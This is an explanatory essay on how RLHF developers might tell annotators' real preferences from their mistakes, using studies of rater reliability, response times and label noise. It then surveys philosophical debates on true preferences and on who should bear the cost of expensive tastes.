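The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language that abbreviates the true theory to a single character. It also concerns an observer who assumes nothing except simplicity, whereas developers assume much more. If they assume that beta is 1 for everyone, enough comparisons do determine the reward gaps, but the answer then depends partly on an assumption that the comparisons can't test. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.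 They infer that people must share many of these assumptions, since people constantly judge what others want and often agree.

One of their examples suggests what other evidence might help. Alice is playing poker and has a full house. Her opponent Bob's confident betting suggests he may have the one hand that beats hers, but she calls his bet. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. An observer could distinguish them by learning how she made the decision, or by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but would still have to assume something about how her decisions relate to her goals.

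### Adding assumptions about the annotator

The simplest assumption is that annotators want accurate answers. Developers can then test them on items with known answers. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) took pairs of long answers and planted one to three wrong numbers, names or dates in one answer of each pair, while trying to leave the style alone. Excluding ties, three annotators agreed with the known answer 76.83% of the time on average. If we set the reward gap to 1, this implies a reliability of about 1.2.

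An annotator's reliability on names and dates may not carry over to drug doses. No test item could measure her reliability on tone, because nobody could write a correct answer key. A developer who wrote his own would be measuring how often she agrees with him. That makes sense under the extension model, but it doesn't identify mistakes by her own standards.

Developers can also include specific mistakes in the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a program that infers a person's tastes together with her false beliefs and her impatience. In its model, a reward that is d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, she prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts for only $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because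 the $110 counts for $3.44 and the $100 for $3.23. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

A person who gives in to temptation might set out for a vegetarian café but stop at a doughnut shop on the way. Evans and colleagues gave their program data on three trips by such a person, two of which ended at the doughnut shop. The program estimated a 59% probability that she preferred the café, while a program that didn't allow for inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts. In another example, the program tested whether a walker might have taken a detour because she wanted noodles and didn't know the noodle shop was closed.

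The researchers also showed routes like these to 120 people, who had already seen the walker choose the café on earlier trips. They rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. This shows that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that either is right about what the walker wants. The program's figure of 59% is also not far from even odds, and it rises if the program starts by assuming less random error.

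A developer could treat the painkiller case similarly by allowing that the annotator may wrongly believe A's dose is safe. Her choice would then no longer suggest that she cares little about accuracy. But the developer has to decide in advance which mistakes to include in the model. If the list is long enough, he can dismiss any choice he dislikes as a mistake.

Response times provide a different sort of evidence. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person accumulates evidence for one option or the other until it reaches a threshold, and then she chooses. A larger reward gap makes the evidence accumulate faster, while a more careful person has a higher threshold. If a is the threshold, v is the speed and the noise has a standard size, then:

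P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(2av)

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The choice probability depends only on the product of the threshold a and the gap v, much as it depends on beta times the reward gap in the usual formula. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that a common version of the model reduces exactly to the Bradley-Terry formula when we ignore the times. But the decision time also depends on the ratio of a to v. If we make the threshold four times as high and the gap a quarter as large, people still choose A 73% of the time, but they take 16 times as long to decide. So we could in principle use decision times to tell careful annotators with a slight preference from ordinary ones with a clear preference.

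In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) use response times to adapt a reward model to a new person from a few examples. They claim that this is impossible with choices alone, but their proof covers only a one-layer network that has to interpret the choices in a single fixed linear step. They also assume a reliability of 1, and in that case enough varied choices would reveal a person's rewards, so the limitation comes from the network rather than from choices in general.

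*ResponseRank* (2025) supports using response times to measure how strong a preference is, but acknowledges that the relationship is complex. For example, longer answers take longer to read, and annotators get interrupted. A more basic problem is that speed doesn't show whether an annotator is right. Someone who never thinks about the dose may choose A almost at once, and the model would treat that quick choice as a strong preference for A.

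Asking annotators for their reasons may not reliably separate preferences from mistakes. If one says she liked the tone and another says the dose looked right, the developer could check the dose and correct only the second, provided the explanations can be trusted. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how far they can be. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, this page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

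Some participants praised the answer they had rejected. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then defended the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. Other participants' reasons matched their original choice, so explanations carry some information. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some may have noticed one but not wanted to complain. Wu's study is small, but it suggests that a plausible reason is weak evidence of why someone chose an answer. It doesn't show that the original choices were mistakes.

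### Measuring annotators' errors

Where there are facts to check, researchers can compare annotators' judgements with them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make language models write in a more or less assertive style. Online workers then checked each answer for seven kinds of error. Their instructions told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a subset themselves, which gave these rates of factual error:

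| Style of the answers | Workers found an error in | Researchers found an error in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Very assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The more assertive answers contained more errors, yet the workers reported fewer. In very assertive answers, the workers reported errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate. The researchers admit their checks weren't strictly unbiased, but bias alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

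Inattention doesn't explain the missed errors well either. In an earlier experiment in the same study, when one of the two answers was to a different question, the workers rated it lower more than 97% of the time. They were attentive, but they probably weren't checking many facts. They earned £0.60 for each pair they checked for errors, and the median worker made over £13 an hour, which leaves less than three minutes to check two answers for seven kinds of error. A developer who removes annotators for failing attention checks will still keep many who miss errors such as a wrong dose.

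The results for length were different. Workers gave longer answers higher quality scores until the answers became repetitive, but they reported more factual errors in both short and long answers than in medium-length ones. So, contrary to a common claim, workers who preferred longer answers didn't necessarily trust them more.

Hosking and colleagues also asked other workers to score overall quality, and compared the scores with the errors the first group had found. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. People may not care much about accuracy, or they may care but not notice the errors. Either could explain the result, so the reward gap and reliability are again mixed together. When workers had to look for errors before scoring, their scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely, which is some evidence for the second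 explanation. But the checklist may also have suggested what they ought to care about.

These error rates come from 2023 systems, so they don't measure how often annotators miss errors in current systems. The 2025 test with planted errors suggests that the weakness remained, since annotators still preferred the less accurate answer in almost a quarter of the cases where they had a preference.

Developers may not notice the effects of labeling errors in a trained reward model. Wu trained two reward models on Anthropic's published comparisons after reversing some of the labels. When Wu reversed 10% of them, the share of comparisons the model predicted correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But reversing about 16% of the labels for the smaller model, or 33% for the larger one, halved the average difference between the scores of chosen and rejected answers.

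Wu almost destroyed the signal by reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores. Reversing the 30% with the widest gaps did much less damage. People presumably make more mistakes on close pairs, so their errors may do more harm than the same number of random ones. This is a guess about real annotators, because Wu introduced the errors artificially.

Annotators can also be wrong about the AI system rather than its outputs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car with two possible routes, a short one along a cliff and a longer, safer one. The short route is better for a perfect driver, but a car that learns to prefer it and drives imperfectly may go over the edge. Two annotators who both want the car to arrive safely could choose different routes because they disagree about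 how well it will drive.

To test whether beliefs have this effect, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster and a more cautious way of driving the same path. Removing people who failed quality checks and balancing the groups left 46 people in each.

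People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more often than people who had seen good driving. A difference this large would be unlikely if the videos had no effect (p = 0.015), but the effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we compared every person in one group with every person in the other, the share of pairs in which the crash viewer was more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the share in which the other person was. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video, and the researchers used only answers given with extreme confidence. The study therefore supports the claim that beliefs can change choices, but it provides little evidence of how much they do so in ordinary annotation.

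Dandekar and colleagues also ran simulations in which accurate beliefs about a program's skill usually helped it learn, but not always. The program moved around a grid with a goal and a cliff, and learned from artificial annotators with different beliefs about its skill. When it moved at random half the time, it did better with annotators who expected this (an average score of −7.36) than with annotators who expected perfect play (−8.45). But when it moved at random only a tenth of the time, it did better with the annotators who expected perfect play, by 3.11 to 1.47.

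This kind of mistake is hard to correct. The annotator may have seen both clips clearly and want the same thing as the developer. The developer can't yet show that she is wrong, because that depends on how well the system will drive after training. He can at least tell her about the system's known weaknesses, as Dandekar and colleagues recommend, or show her how it currently drives.

### What would make a choice a mistake?

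Hosking and colleagues could count errors because they could check the workers' answers against facts. Many other judgements have no such facts to check against, so developers need a different test of whether someone chose wrongly.

In 1977, John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences that a person's behaviour shows from her true preferences, which are those she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. By this standard, a choice is a mistake if it goes against her true preferences.

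By this test, the annotator who overlooked the wrong dose made a mistake. The developer can run a version of the test by showing the correction to some annotators and asking them to choose again. If most of them switch, the developer has good evidence for correcting similar choices by other annotators.

The annotator who likes the plain tone would probably still prefer it after learning every fact about painkillers. But A is plainer partly because it leaves out the conditions and the advice about seeing a doctor. If she thinks these never matter, new information might change her mind about them without changing her taste in tone. In that case, the test supports rewriting the answer in a plain tone with the warning included, but not teaching the reward model that she really wanted B's style.

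Taken literally, though, the test produces odd results. Someone who knew everything about painkillers wouldn't need either answer, so her preferences wouldn't help choose between them. In the 1980s, the philosopher Peter Railton suggested asking instead what the patient's informed self would want her actual self to want. This works better, because an informed adviser would remember that the actual patient doesn't know the dose. But the developer now has to predict the advice of someone who doesn't exist. If he dislikes a preference, he can always claim that the patient would give it up if she understood one more fact. The test is most trustworthy when the missing fact is specific and the developer can tell the patient what it is.

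Another approach tries to stay closer to what people choose. *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, by Bernheim and Rangel, uses the term "ancillary conditions" for things like how the options are presented. Standard economics assumes that choices don't depend on these conditions, but they often do. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, therefore propose a cautious rule. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. If she chooses x under some conditions and y under others, the rule doesn't rank them. It therefore never overrules a choice, but it leaves some questions unanswered.

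Bernheim and Rangel allow the rule to be refined by discarding choices that a person made while misperceiving her options, provided there is independent evidence of the misperception. It isn't enough that the choice looks foolish. Suppose an annotator picks answer A when the interface doesn't highlight the dose, and answer B when it does. The basic rule doesn't rank the two answers. But if a follow-up question shows that she misread the dose the first time, the developer can drop that choice, and B becomes her unambiguous choice.

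It is less clear what to do if she read the dose correctly but didn't know it was dangerous. If such ignorance counts as misperception, the refinement covers her case, but it could also cast doubt on a huge number of ordinary choices, because people rarely know all the consequences. Developers could limit the refinement to false beliefs about facts that annotators were supposed to judge. That seems sensible, though it is another normative assumption.

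The method favours leaving the preference for a plain tone alone. If the annotator picks the plain answer at different times of day and on either side of the screen, she chooses it unambiguously, and no misperception justifies discarding her choices. But ordinary RLHF data can't show this consistency, because most annotators see each pair only once, and a single choice satisfies the rule trivially. When ten people repeated their comparisons in the test, they failed to favour the same answer 32% of the time, so the rule would leave many of those pairs unranked.

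When people depart from the standard theory of rational choice, economists often treat this as a mistake and try to reconstruct what those people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this practice preference purification and object to it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that it assumes everyone has an inner rational agent, with stable preferences that don't depend on context, trapped inside a psychological shell. They see no good reason to believe in this agent. Thoma (2020), discussing Sugden's later book, calls his version of the argument a powerful critique.

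An annotator who slightly favours whichever answer appears on the left might still do so with unlimited time, perfect attention and every relevant fact. She needn't have made an error in reasoning, because both answers are good and something has to decide between them. There may be no fact about which answer she really prefers. This is a more serious problem than Armstrong and Mindermann's, since their result is compatible with a true reward function existing and shows only that behaviour doesn't reveal it.

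The objection doesn't seem to rule out correcting the annotator's choice of the answer with the wrong dose. A developer needs to know only that she wanted a safe answer and that this one wasn't safe, not that she has a complete and consistent ranking of all possible answers. But the objection has some force in less extreme cases. If A only rounds the dose slightly, whether she would accept less precision for plainer wording may depend on the context, and she may have no settled view for the developer to recover.

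Not everyone who wants to correct mistakes believes in an inner rational agent. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, usually understood as how well a person's attitudes fit together. On this view, the annotator who missed the dose is mistaken because her choice conflicts with her own wish for a safe answer. The annotator who likes plain speech has no such conflict, so there is nothing to correct. This seems to explain the two cases better than an account that requires an inner rational agent, although it doesn't tell us which attitude should give way when two conflict.

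An annotator may favour an answer because it is on the left. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* argues that approaches to such cases differ mainly in which of two principles they use to infer from behaviour the preferences that should count. One principle is that these preferences must not depend on context. The other is consumer sovereignty, which roughly means that people's own choices decide. A developer who shows every pair in both orders and averages the results is applying the first principle. That is surely reasonable for left and right, since nobody is likely to want an answer's position to matter. It is harder to justify when the context is a patient's tiredness or pain, which might give them a good reason to want fewer words.

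## Whether people are responsible for their preferences

The annotator who likes plain speech has made no mistake, but a system that follows her preference may serve other people less well. Satisfying some preferences places a burden on somebody, and political philosophers have argued since the 1970s about who should bear it. Their examples are mostly about money, and the argument grew out of a disagreement about equality.

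In 1979, Amartya Sen asked people who believe in equality what they wanted to equalise. Welfare is a natural answer. *What Is Equality?* (Dworkin, 1981) explains that money seems to matter only because of the lives it lets people lead, so caring about equal bank balances rather than equally good lives can look like a fetish. In this debate, "welfare" means either enjoyment or the satisfaction of preferences, and most of the arguments apply to both. But equalising welfare would mean giving more money to people who are hard to satisfy than to people who are easy to satisfy.

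In this debate, holding someone responsible for a preference means letting her bear its cost, not blaming her. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, writes that people can have all kinds of reasons for developing a costly taste and that whether they do so is their own business, but that it is "nobody else's business to pick up the tab". Each theory of fairness therefore needs a responsibility cut, a line between the traits whose consequences a person must bear and the traits for which others owe her compensation.

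Many of these theories use Dworkin's distinction between option luck and brute luck. Option luck is the outcome of a gamble the person could have avoided, such as a bet on a horse. Brute luck is any other luck, such as being born blind. Someone who turns down fire insurance for her house is taking a gamble, so if the house burns down, her loss is at least partly option luck.

### Expensive tastes

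In 1982, John Rawls compared a person content with a diet of milk, bread and beans with another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. A society that wanted them to be equally satisfied would have to give the second person a higher income, simply because she is harder to please. She has an expensive taste, a preference that takes more resources than usual to satisfy to the same degree.

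Rawls thought society should give people fair shares of what he called primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which are useful whatever else a person wants. People should then make the best of their shares, without compensation for costly tastes. His reason, which Cohen quotes, was that citizens have some part in forming their own preferences. Compensating them would treat them as "passive carriers of desires" who couldn't have shown more foresight or self-discipline.

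Cohen points out that holding people responsible for their tastes is inconsistent with what Rawls had written about effort in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls declined to reward people for working hard, because natural ability and good fortune influence how hard people try and nobody can measure by how much. People therefore get no credit for their effort but bear the full burden of their tastes, though they are partly responsible for both. Rawls could avoid the inconsistency by relying less on how a taste arose, and Cohen notes that he moved in this direction. Someone who knows what income to expect can usually plan around a taste, even if she never chose it. This is a better argument, though it is hard on anyone whose taste is too strong to plan around.

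Dworkin imagines a wealthy man drawing up his will. One of his children is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, one hopes to go into politics, one is a poet with humble needs, and one is a sculptor who works in costly materials. If the father wants them to have equal welfare, he should probably leave the poet least. Dworkin thinks most people would agree that the blind child has a claim to more and deny that the playboy does. He places the politician and the sculptor in between.

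Equality of welfare doesn't explain that pattern, since the blind child and the playboy both need extra money to reach the same level. In Dworkin's later example, Louis deliberately trains himself to like luxuries such as ancient claret and plovers' eggs, and afterwards he can't reach an ordinary level of welfare without them. If society guaranteed equal welfare, it would have to raise his allowance each time he developed a more expensive taste, and people with simpler tastes would pay for it.

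Almost everyone in this debate agrees that Louis shouldn't get the extra money, but they disagree about why. Their reasons determine whether people who, unlike Louis, never chose their tastes should get extra money.

### Dworkin's identification test

Dworkin proposed equality of resources in place of equality of welfare. In his hypothetical auction, everyone starts with the same amount of money and bids for everything the society owns. The result is fair if it passes the envy test, meaning that nobody prefers someone else's bundle of goods to her own. Each person's bundle then depends on what she wants and on how much other people want the same things. Louis can buy claret, but he will have less money left for everything else.

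People also differ in talent and health, which an auction of goods doesn't equalise. Dworkin therefore needed a reason to compensate for these and not for tastes. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A person's values and ambitions define what would count as a successful life for her. Her abilities, health and money are means to that life or obstacles to it.
2. She normally identifies with her preferences, in the sense that she doesn't wish to be without them.
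3. A handicap is something that gets in the way of the life she wants. If she identifies with a preference, it helps to define the life she wants, so she can't consistently regard it as a handicap.
4. She can regard poor eyesight or a lack of talent as a handicap without changing her mind about what she wants.
5. Equality requires compensation for handicaps, but otherwise people should pay for what they want out of a fair share.

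Dworkin holds people responsible for what belongs to the person, but not for their circumstances. He counts tastes and ambitions as part of the person, and physical and mental powers as part of her circumstances. An opera lover may complain that she is poor or deaf, but she can't ask others to compensate her for loving opera while insisting that she wouldn't give it up.

For disabilities, Dworkin proposes a hypothetical insurance market, described in notes for a course at Pomona College (2017). We ask how much cover the average member of society would have bought against a condition if nobody knew who had it. The state then collects the premiums as taxes and pays the benefits to people with the condition. A person born blind never chose her level of cover, so the scheme doesn't turn her brute luck into option luck as real insurance would, but Dworkin thought it was as close as a society could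 get.

Cravings are an exception. Suppose a man longs for music that is hard to obtain and wishes he didn't, because the longing interferes with the rest of his life and frustrates him when he can't satisfy it. He doesn't identify with the longing, so Dworkin treats it as a handicap, like a bad leg. We can call this the identification test. Others may owe a person compensation for a preference only if she would rather not have it, and it makes no difference whether she chose it.

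Dworkin also argues against comparing how successful people think their lives are. Jack and Jill have the same resources, similar health and careers, and about as much enjoyment from day to day. Jack thinks any busy, engaged life is worthwhile. Jill has read Nietzsche and thinks her own life doesn't amount to much. Dworkin sees no reason to transfer money from Jack to Jill, since they differ in their philosophy and not in how they live. He argues that what each can reasonably regret should matter instead. But nobody can reasonably regret not having an unfairly large share, so we can't work out what is reasonable to regret until we know what a fair share is.

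That last step shows that a theory based on regret needs a separate account of fair shares, but not that the account has to be Dworkin's. As Cohen replies, a fair share might be one that gives people an equal chance of welfare.

### Choice or luck

In Cohen's main counterexample, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul loves photography, which he can't afford. Paul could afford to fish, but he hates fishing and couldn't have helped hating it, so his life is much less pleasant than Fred's. He has no claim under Dworkin's envy test, because he could have everything Fred has and doesn't want it. He may also have no claim under the identification test, because he may not wish to stop loving photography. Cohen thinks a society committed to equality should subsidise Paul's photography, as towns subsidise leisure centres.

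Cohen would therefore draw the line between choice and luck. Others owe Louis nothing, because he trained himself to like claret, but they owe Paul something, because he didn't choose his taste and can't now get rid of it. The same distinction applies to abilities, so someone who recklessly failed to develop her talents has no better claim than someone who recklessly developed a taste for luxury.

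Cohen argues that Dworkin's distinction between tastes and abilities seems plausible only because people assume it separates what they choose from what they don't. Dworkin describes people as forming their ambitions with a sense of the burden those ambitions place on others. But people don't form all of their tastes, and they do form some of their abilities, for instance by practising the piano. Someone may choose a career without having chosen to prefer it. Cohen also doubts that there is any ordinary sense in which tastes belong to "the person" but intelligence doesn't.

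He then challenges the identification test. Some people have a strong craving but never ask whether they would rather be without it, and it seems unfair to deny them help for being unreflective. If someone does wish to be rid of a preference and still has it, the natural explanation is that she can't help having it, so perhaps we sympathise because the craving is involuntary. Cohen suggests considering a case where the person could have avoided the preference. If a wise teacher had warned the man that his taste for rare music would make him miserable, and he had cultivated it anyway, Dworkin might feel less inclined to help him, although the man would now dislike the taste just as much.

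The most important objection is that people can identify with a preference and still reasonably complain that it is expensive to satisfy. A music lover with little money may be glad to love the music she loves, and still think it bad luck that it costs so much to hear. In Cohen's words, she can take responsibility for the taste "while reasonably denying responsibility for needing a lot of resources to satisfy it". Dworkin seems right that she can't consistently call the taste itself a handicap, but her complaint is about the price of the music.

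Someone defending Dworkin could answer that prices aren't a matter of luck in the way blindness is. Claret is expensive partly because other people want it too, and whoever drinks it leaves less for them. This reply works well for Louis but is less convincing for Paul. In one version of the example, photography is expensive because so few people like it that manufacturers can't make the equipment in bulk, so Paul isn't outbidding many other photographers. His equipment still takes more labour and materials to make than Fred's fishing rod, though, and other people have to provide them.

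Cohen also thinks Dworkin treats work and leisure inconsistently. Dworkin thinks it is unfair if one man can earn his living at a job he enjoys, because other people happen to want what he likes producing, while another man can't. But he sees no unfairness if one man can afford a hobby he enjoys because other people happen to share it, while another man can't. In both cases, the advantage depends on the same kind of luck in what other people want.

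### What should people have an equal chance of?

In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, Arneson (1989) argues for a version of the choice view that keeps welfare as the thing to equalise. He starts by observing that people are troubled by the gap between rich and poor, not only by how little the poor have. He proposes measuring that gap by opportunity for welfare. Each person faces a tree of possible decisions over her life. Roughly, two people have equal opportunity if they could expect equal welfare provided that each was as prudent as we could reasonably expect her to be.

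The full definition is stricter. When people become responsible adults, each person's best sequence of decisions must offer the same expected welfare, as must each person's second-best sequence, and so on. Suppose Ann and Bob each have three possible sequences, which would bring them 100, 80 and 20 units of welfare. If Ann takes the first and Bob takes the last, he ends up much worse off but has no claim on her. If Bob's sequences would have brought him only 70, 50 and 10, he would have a claim even if he had chosen the best one.

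Arneson therefore holds people responsible for what they do with their options, but not for the options they have. A taste that someone couldn't avoid lowers the value of her options, so it counts as a disadvantage even if she is glad to have it. The starting age matters because people form many of their tastes before they could reasonably be expected to consider the cost. A Stanford guide to equality of opportunity gives the example of children who would rather play than work at school. They don't seem responsible for that choice, at least up to a certain age.

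Cohen considers equal opportunity for welfare an improvement on equality of welfare, but he thinks neither welfare nor resources can be the only thing that counts. A man whose legs are paralysed should get a wheelchair even if he is so cheerful that he has more opportunity for happiness than most people. If the same man can move his arms unusually well but suffers severe pain afterwards, he should also get an expensive medicine for the pain, although it doesn't make up for any lack of physical ability. Describing him as lacking the capacity to avoid pain would just be another way of saying that his welfare matters. Cohen therefore wants people to have equal access to "advantage", which includes both resources and welfare.

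Cohen and Arneson disagree about Jude, another of Dworkin's characters. Jude used to be happy with very little. Then he read Hemingway, wanted to watch bullfights, and needed money for trips to Spain. Even so, he needs less than other people to reach an average level of welfare. As Cohen reads it, Arneson's equal opportunity for welfare would keep Jude poor, because he could have kept his modest desires. Dworkin's theory would ignore his tastes and give him a normal income. Cohen would give him enough for the trips but less than a normal income, because he gets so much welfare out of each pound. That seems sensible, but it depends on weighing resources against welfare. Cohen is uneasy about his answer and admits that he has no systematic way of doing this weighing.

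Any theory based on choice also needs a way to tell which choices are free. Cohen accepts that this may leave political philosophy "up to our necks in the free will problem". He partly solves this by treating choice as a matter of degree. For example, the more a person knew about how expensive a taste would be, the weaker her complaint about the expense. This makes the free will problem less urgent but does not remove it. Dworkin's test has an advantage, since it is easier to find out whether someone wishes to be rid of a preference than how freely she acquired it.

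### Scanlon's doubts about choice

Thomas Scanlon thought that whether people should be compensated for a taste depends on how urgent the interest is by a standard that others can share, rather than on whether they chose the taste or identify with it. In "Preference and Urgency" (1975), he gave the example of a man who would willingly go without a decent diet to pay for a monument to his god. Scanlon argued that strangers don't necessarily have as much reason to help the man build it as to help him eat, even if both would cost them the same, because the man's own ranking doesn't settle how strong his claim on them is.

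Scanlon then asked why it seems relevant that people can cultivate their tastes. He thought a man would have the same claim on others whether he had taken up an interest deliberately or slipped into it through chance encounters. It matters that he could have chosen to develop the interest, because this shows that he might never have had it. The interest is therefore peripheral, however much he now cares about it. On this account, Louis gets no help because a taste for plovers' eggs is idiosyncratic, and he still wouldn't get any if he had been born with it.

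Cohen argues that how someone came to have a preference matters. He asks us to imagine two people with the same expensive interest, which neither can now lose. One developed it knowing full well what it would cost, while the other acquired it without realizing, or before anyone could have foreseen that it would become expensive. Cohen thinks we might help the first out of charity, but that justice gives us more reason to help the second.

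He also questions the inference that an interest isn't urgent because the person might not have had it. Many people have no religion, yet a believer's interest in practising hers seems urgent. Scanlon had anticipated this and suggested that religion "or something like it" has a central place in everyone's life. Cohen asks how this something must resemble religion. If it only has to matter enormously to the person, then photography may qualify for Paul, and each person's own ranking again decides what is urgent. This is a good objection to Scanlon's argument that choice is unimportant. It doesn't undermine his comparison of food with monuments, and Cohen agrees that deciding what counts as an advantage takes some objective judgement.

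Scanlon did persuade Cohen to change his view with a later example, about people whose religion makes them feel terribly guilty. They usually didn't choose their religion, so the choice view seems to imply that others should compensate them for the guilt. Scanlon found this distinctly odd, because believers think their religion is true and don't regard its burdens as bad luck.

Cohen responds that others should compensate someone for a disadvantage only if she didn't choose it and would also get rid of it if she could. The believer thinks she ought to feel guilty, so she wouldn't give the feeling up. A lover of Alban Berg's music wouldn't give up her taste either, but she would gladly do without the high price of hearing it performed, since the price is no part of what makes the music good. Similarly, a poor believer could ask for help with the fare for a pilgrimage, but not if her religion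 valued the journey because it was expensive.

The new condition brings Cohen a little closer to Dworkin, because it takes into account what people endorse. But Cohen asks whether a person endorses the burden, while Dworkin asks whether the person endorses the preference. The two tests give different results for Paul, who didn't choose to love photography and is glad that he does, but wishes it were cheaper.

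| View | Where the responsibility cut falls | Should others help Paul pay for photography? |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Between a fair share of primary goods and what a person wants to do with it | No, he should plan within his share |
| Dworkin | Between the person, including her preferences, and her circumstances | No, because he identifies with the preference |
| Arneson | Between the options a person has and the choices she makes among them | Yes, if his taste leaves him with worse options for welfare than other people |
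| Cohen in 1989 | Between choice and luck, in both welfare and resources | Yes, because he neither chose nor welcomes the expense |
| Scanlon | Between interests that are urgent by a shared standard and peripheral ones | Probably not, however he came by the taste |

### Bad luck in preferences and bad luck in prices

Dworkin replied in his book *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) that the choice view, equal opportunity for welfare, was meant to replace equality of welfare but is the same view "under a different name". Louis chose to cultivate a taste for claret because he already wanted something else, perhaps to be a person of refinement. If people have a claim to compensation for whatever they didn't choose, then Louis has a claim too, because he didn't choose the earlier desire that led him to cultivate the taste.

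This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a choice counts only if the person also chose the motives behind it, because nobody's choices meet that standard. But Cohen treated choice as a matter of degree. On that view, Louis can be more responsible than Paul even though neither chose his deepest motives, because Louis knew the price and could have stopped, while Paul had no alternative. Still, the reply shows that defenders of the choice view need a reason to stop the inquiry at Louis's decision and not go further back.

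Dworkin later distinguished two ways a taste could be unlucky. Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, explains them with two men who have £10 each. Steve gets 10 units of welfare from a steak and 1 from a hamburger, and Harry gets the reverse. A steak costs £10 and a hamburger £2. Harry can get 50 units by buying five hamburgers, while Steve can get at most 10, by buying one steak.

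Steve used to have Harry's taste and deliberately changed it when both foods cost £2. He couldn't have foreseen that steak would become so expensive. At the old prices, his £10 would have bought five steaks and given him the same 50 units as Harry. Because he chose his preference, he may have no complaint about preference luck, which is bad luck in having that preference. But he does have bad price luck, because the preference became expensive through no choice of his.

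Cohen took up this point in "Expensive Taste Rides Again" (2004). He clarified that others can refuse to help a person only if she is responsible for the expense of her taste, and that being responsible for the taste itself isn't enough. So Steve has a claim to others' help, but he wouldn't if he had known that steak would probably become expensive and had gambled that it wouldn't.

In his other, bigger change, Cohen separated brute tastes, such as his own liking for Diet Coke, from judgmental tastes, which rest on a belief that the thing is valuable. He had previously denied compensation to anyone who knowingly developed an expensive taste. Now he thought that someone who develops a taste for Berg because she believes the music is great may have a claim to compensation, even though she chose to develop the taste. Expecting her to give up or ration something she believes in because of its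 price would mean asking her to accept what Cohen, quoted by Knight, calls "an alienation from what is deep".

By 2004, Dworkin and Cohen drew opposite conclusions from the fact that people identify with their preferences. Dworkin took it as a reason to deny compensation, while Cohen thought it could strengthen a person's claim. On Cohen's later view, someone who endorses a taste they didn't choose has a strong claim to compensation, and someone who chose their taste may have one too. Responsibility then depends on whether others could reasonably have expected the person to avoid the taste, not simply on whether it came from choice or luck.

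Knight doubts that this view still denies compensation to anyone, except perhaps in a few special cases. A person would be denied compensation only if her taste were both chosen and brute. If someone's upbringing gave her a taste for Diet Coke, she didn't choose it. If she set out to acquire the taste, she must have seen some value in doing so. She might try a can out of curiosity, because she has decided to live as a free spirit, or because she makes her decisions by rolling dice. Knight argues that in each case, refusing the drink would have meant going against one of her own value judgements. Cohen must therefore either accept that she should be compensated too, which comes close to equality of welfare, or explain why her judgement counts for less than the Berg lover's.

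There seems to be an explanation, at least for simple curiosity. Cohen's argument was about asking people to give up something deep, and few people would feel alienated from themselves if they passed up a can of Diet Coke. But this makes depth the test, and depth is hard to measure from outside. The test also gives people with well-developed opinions about art a better claim than people who just enjoy something, which is an odd result for a theory of equality. Knight suggests, more cautiously, that a person's value judgements might be an obstacle to holding her fully responsible for a taste. We would then have to find out how much those judgements limited what she could do.

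### Anderson's objection

In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued that the attempt to separate choice from luck was a mistake. She called its supporters luck egalitarians. In "Luck Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism" (2000), Arneson described the ideal she was attacking as a society in which inequalities in life prospects come only from voluntary choices or faulty conduct for which people can reasonably be held responsible.

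Anderson thought such a society would treat people badly whether or not it held them responsible for their disadvantages. It would abandon people whose own bad decisions had left them in desperate need, such as a driver without health insurance who causes an accident. It would also insult the people it helped, because they would have to show that they were inferior in talent, looks or temperament to qualify. And it would force citizens to pay for one another's private projects. She singled out Arneson's willingness to subsidise very costly religious ceremonies under certain conditions, and Cohen's willingness to compensate people who are gloomy by temperament or bored by every cheap hobby.

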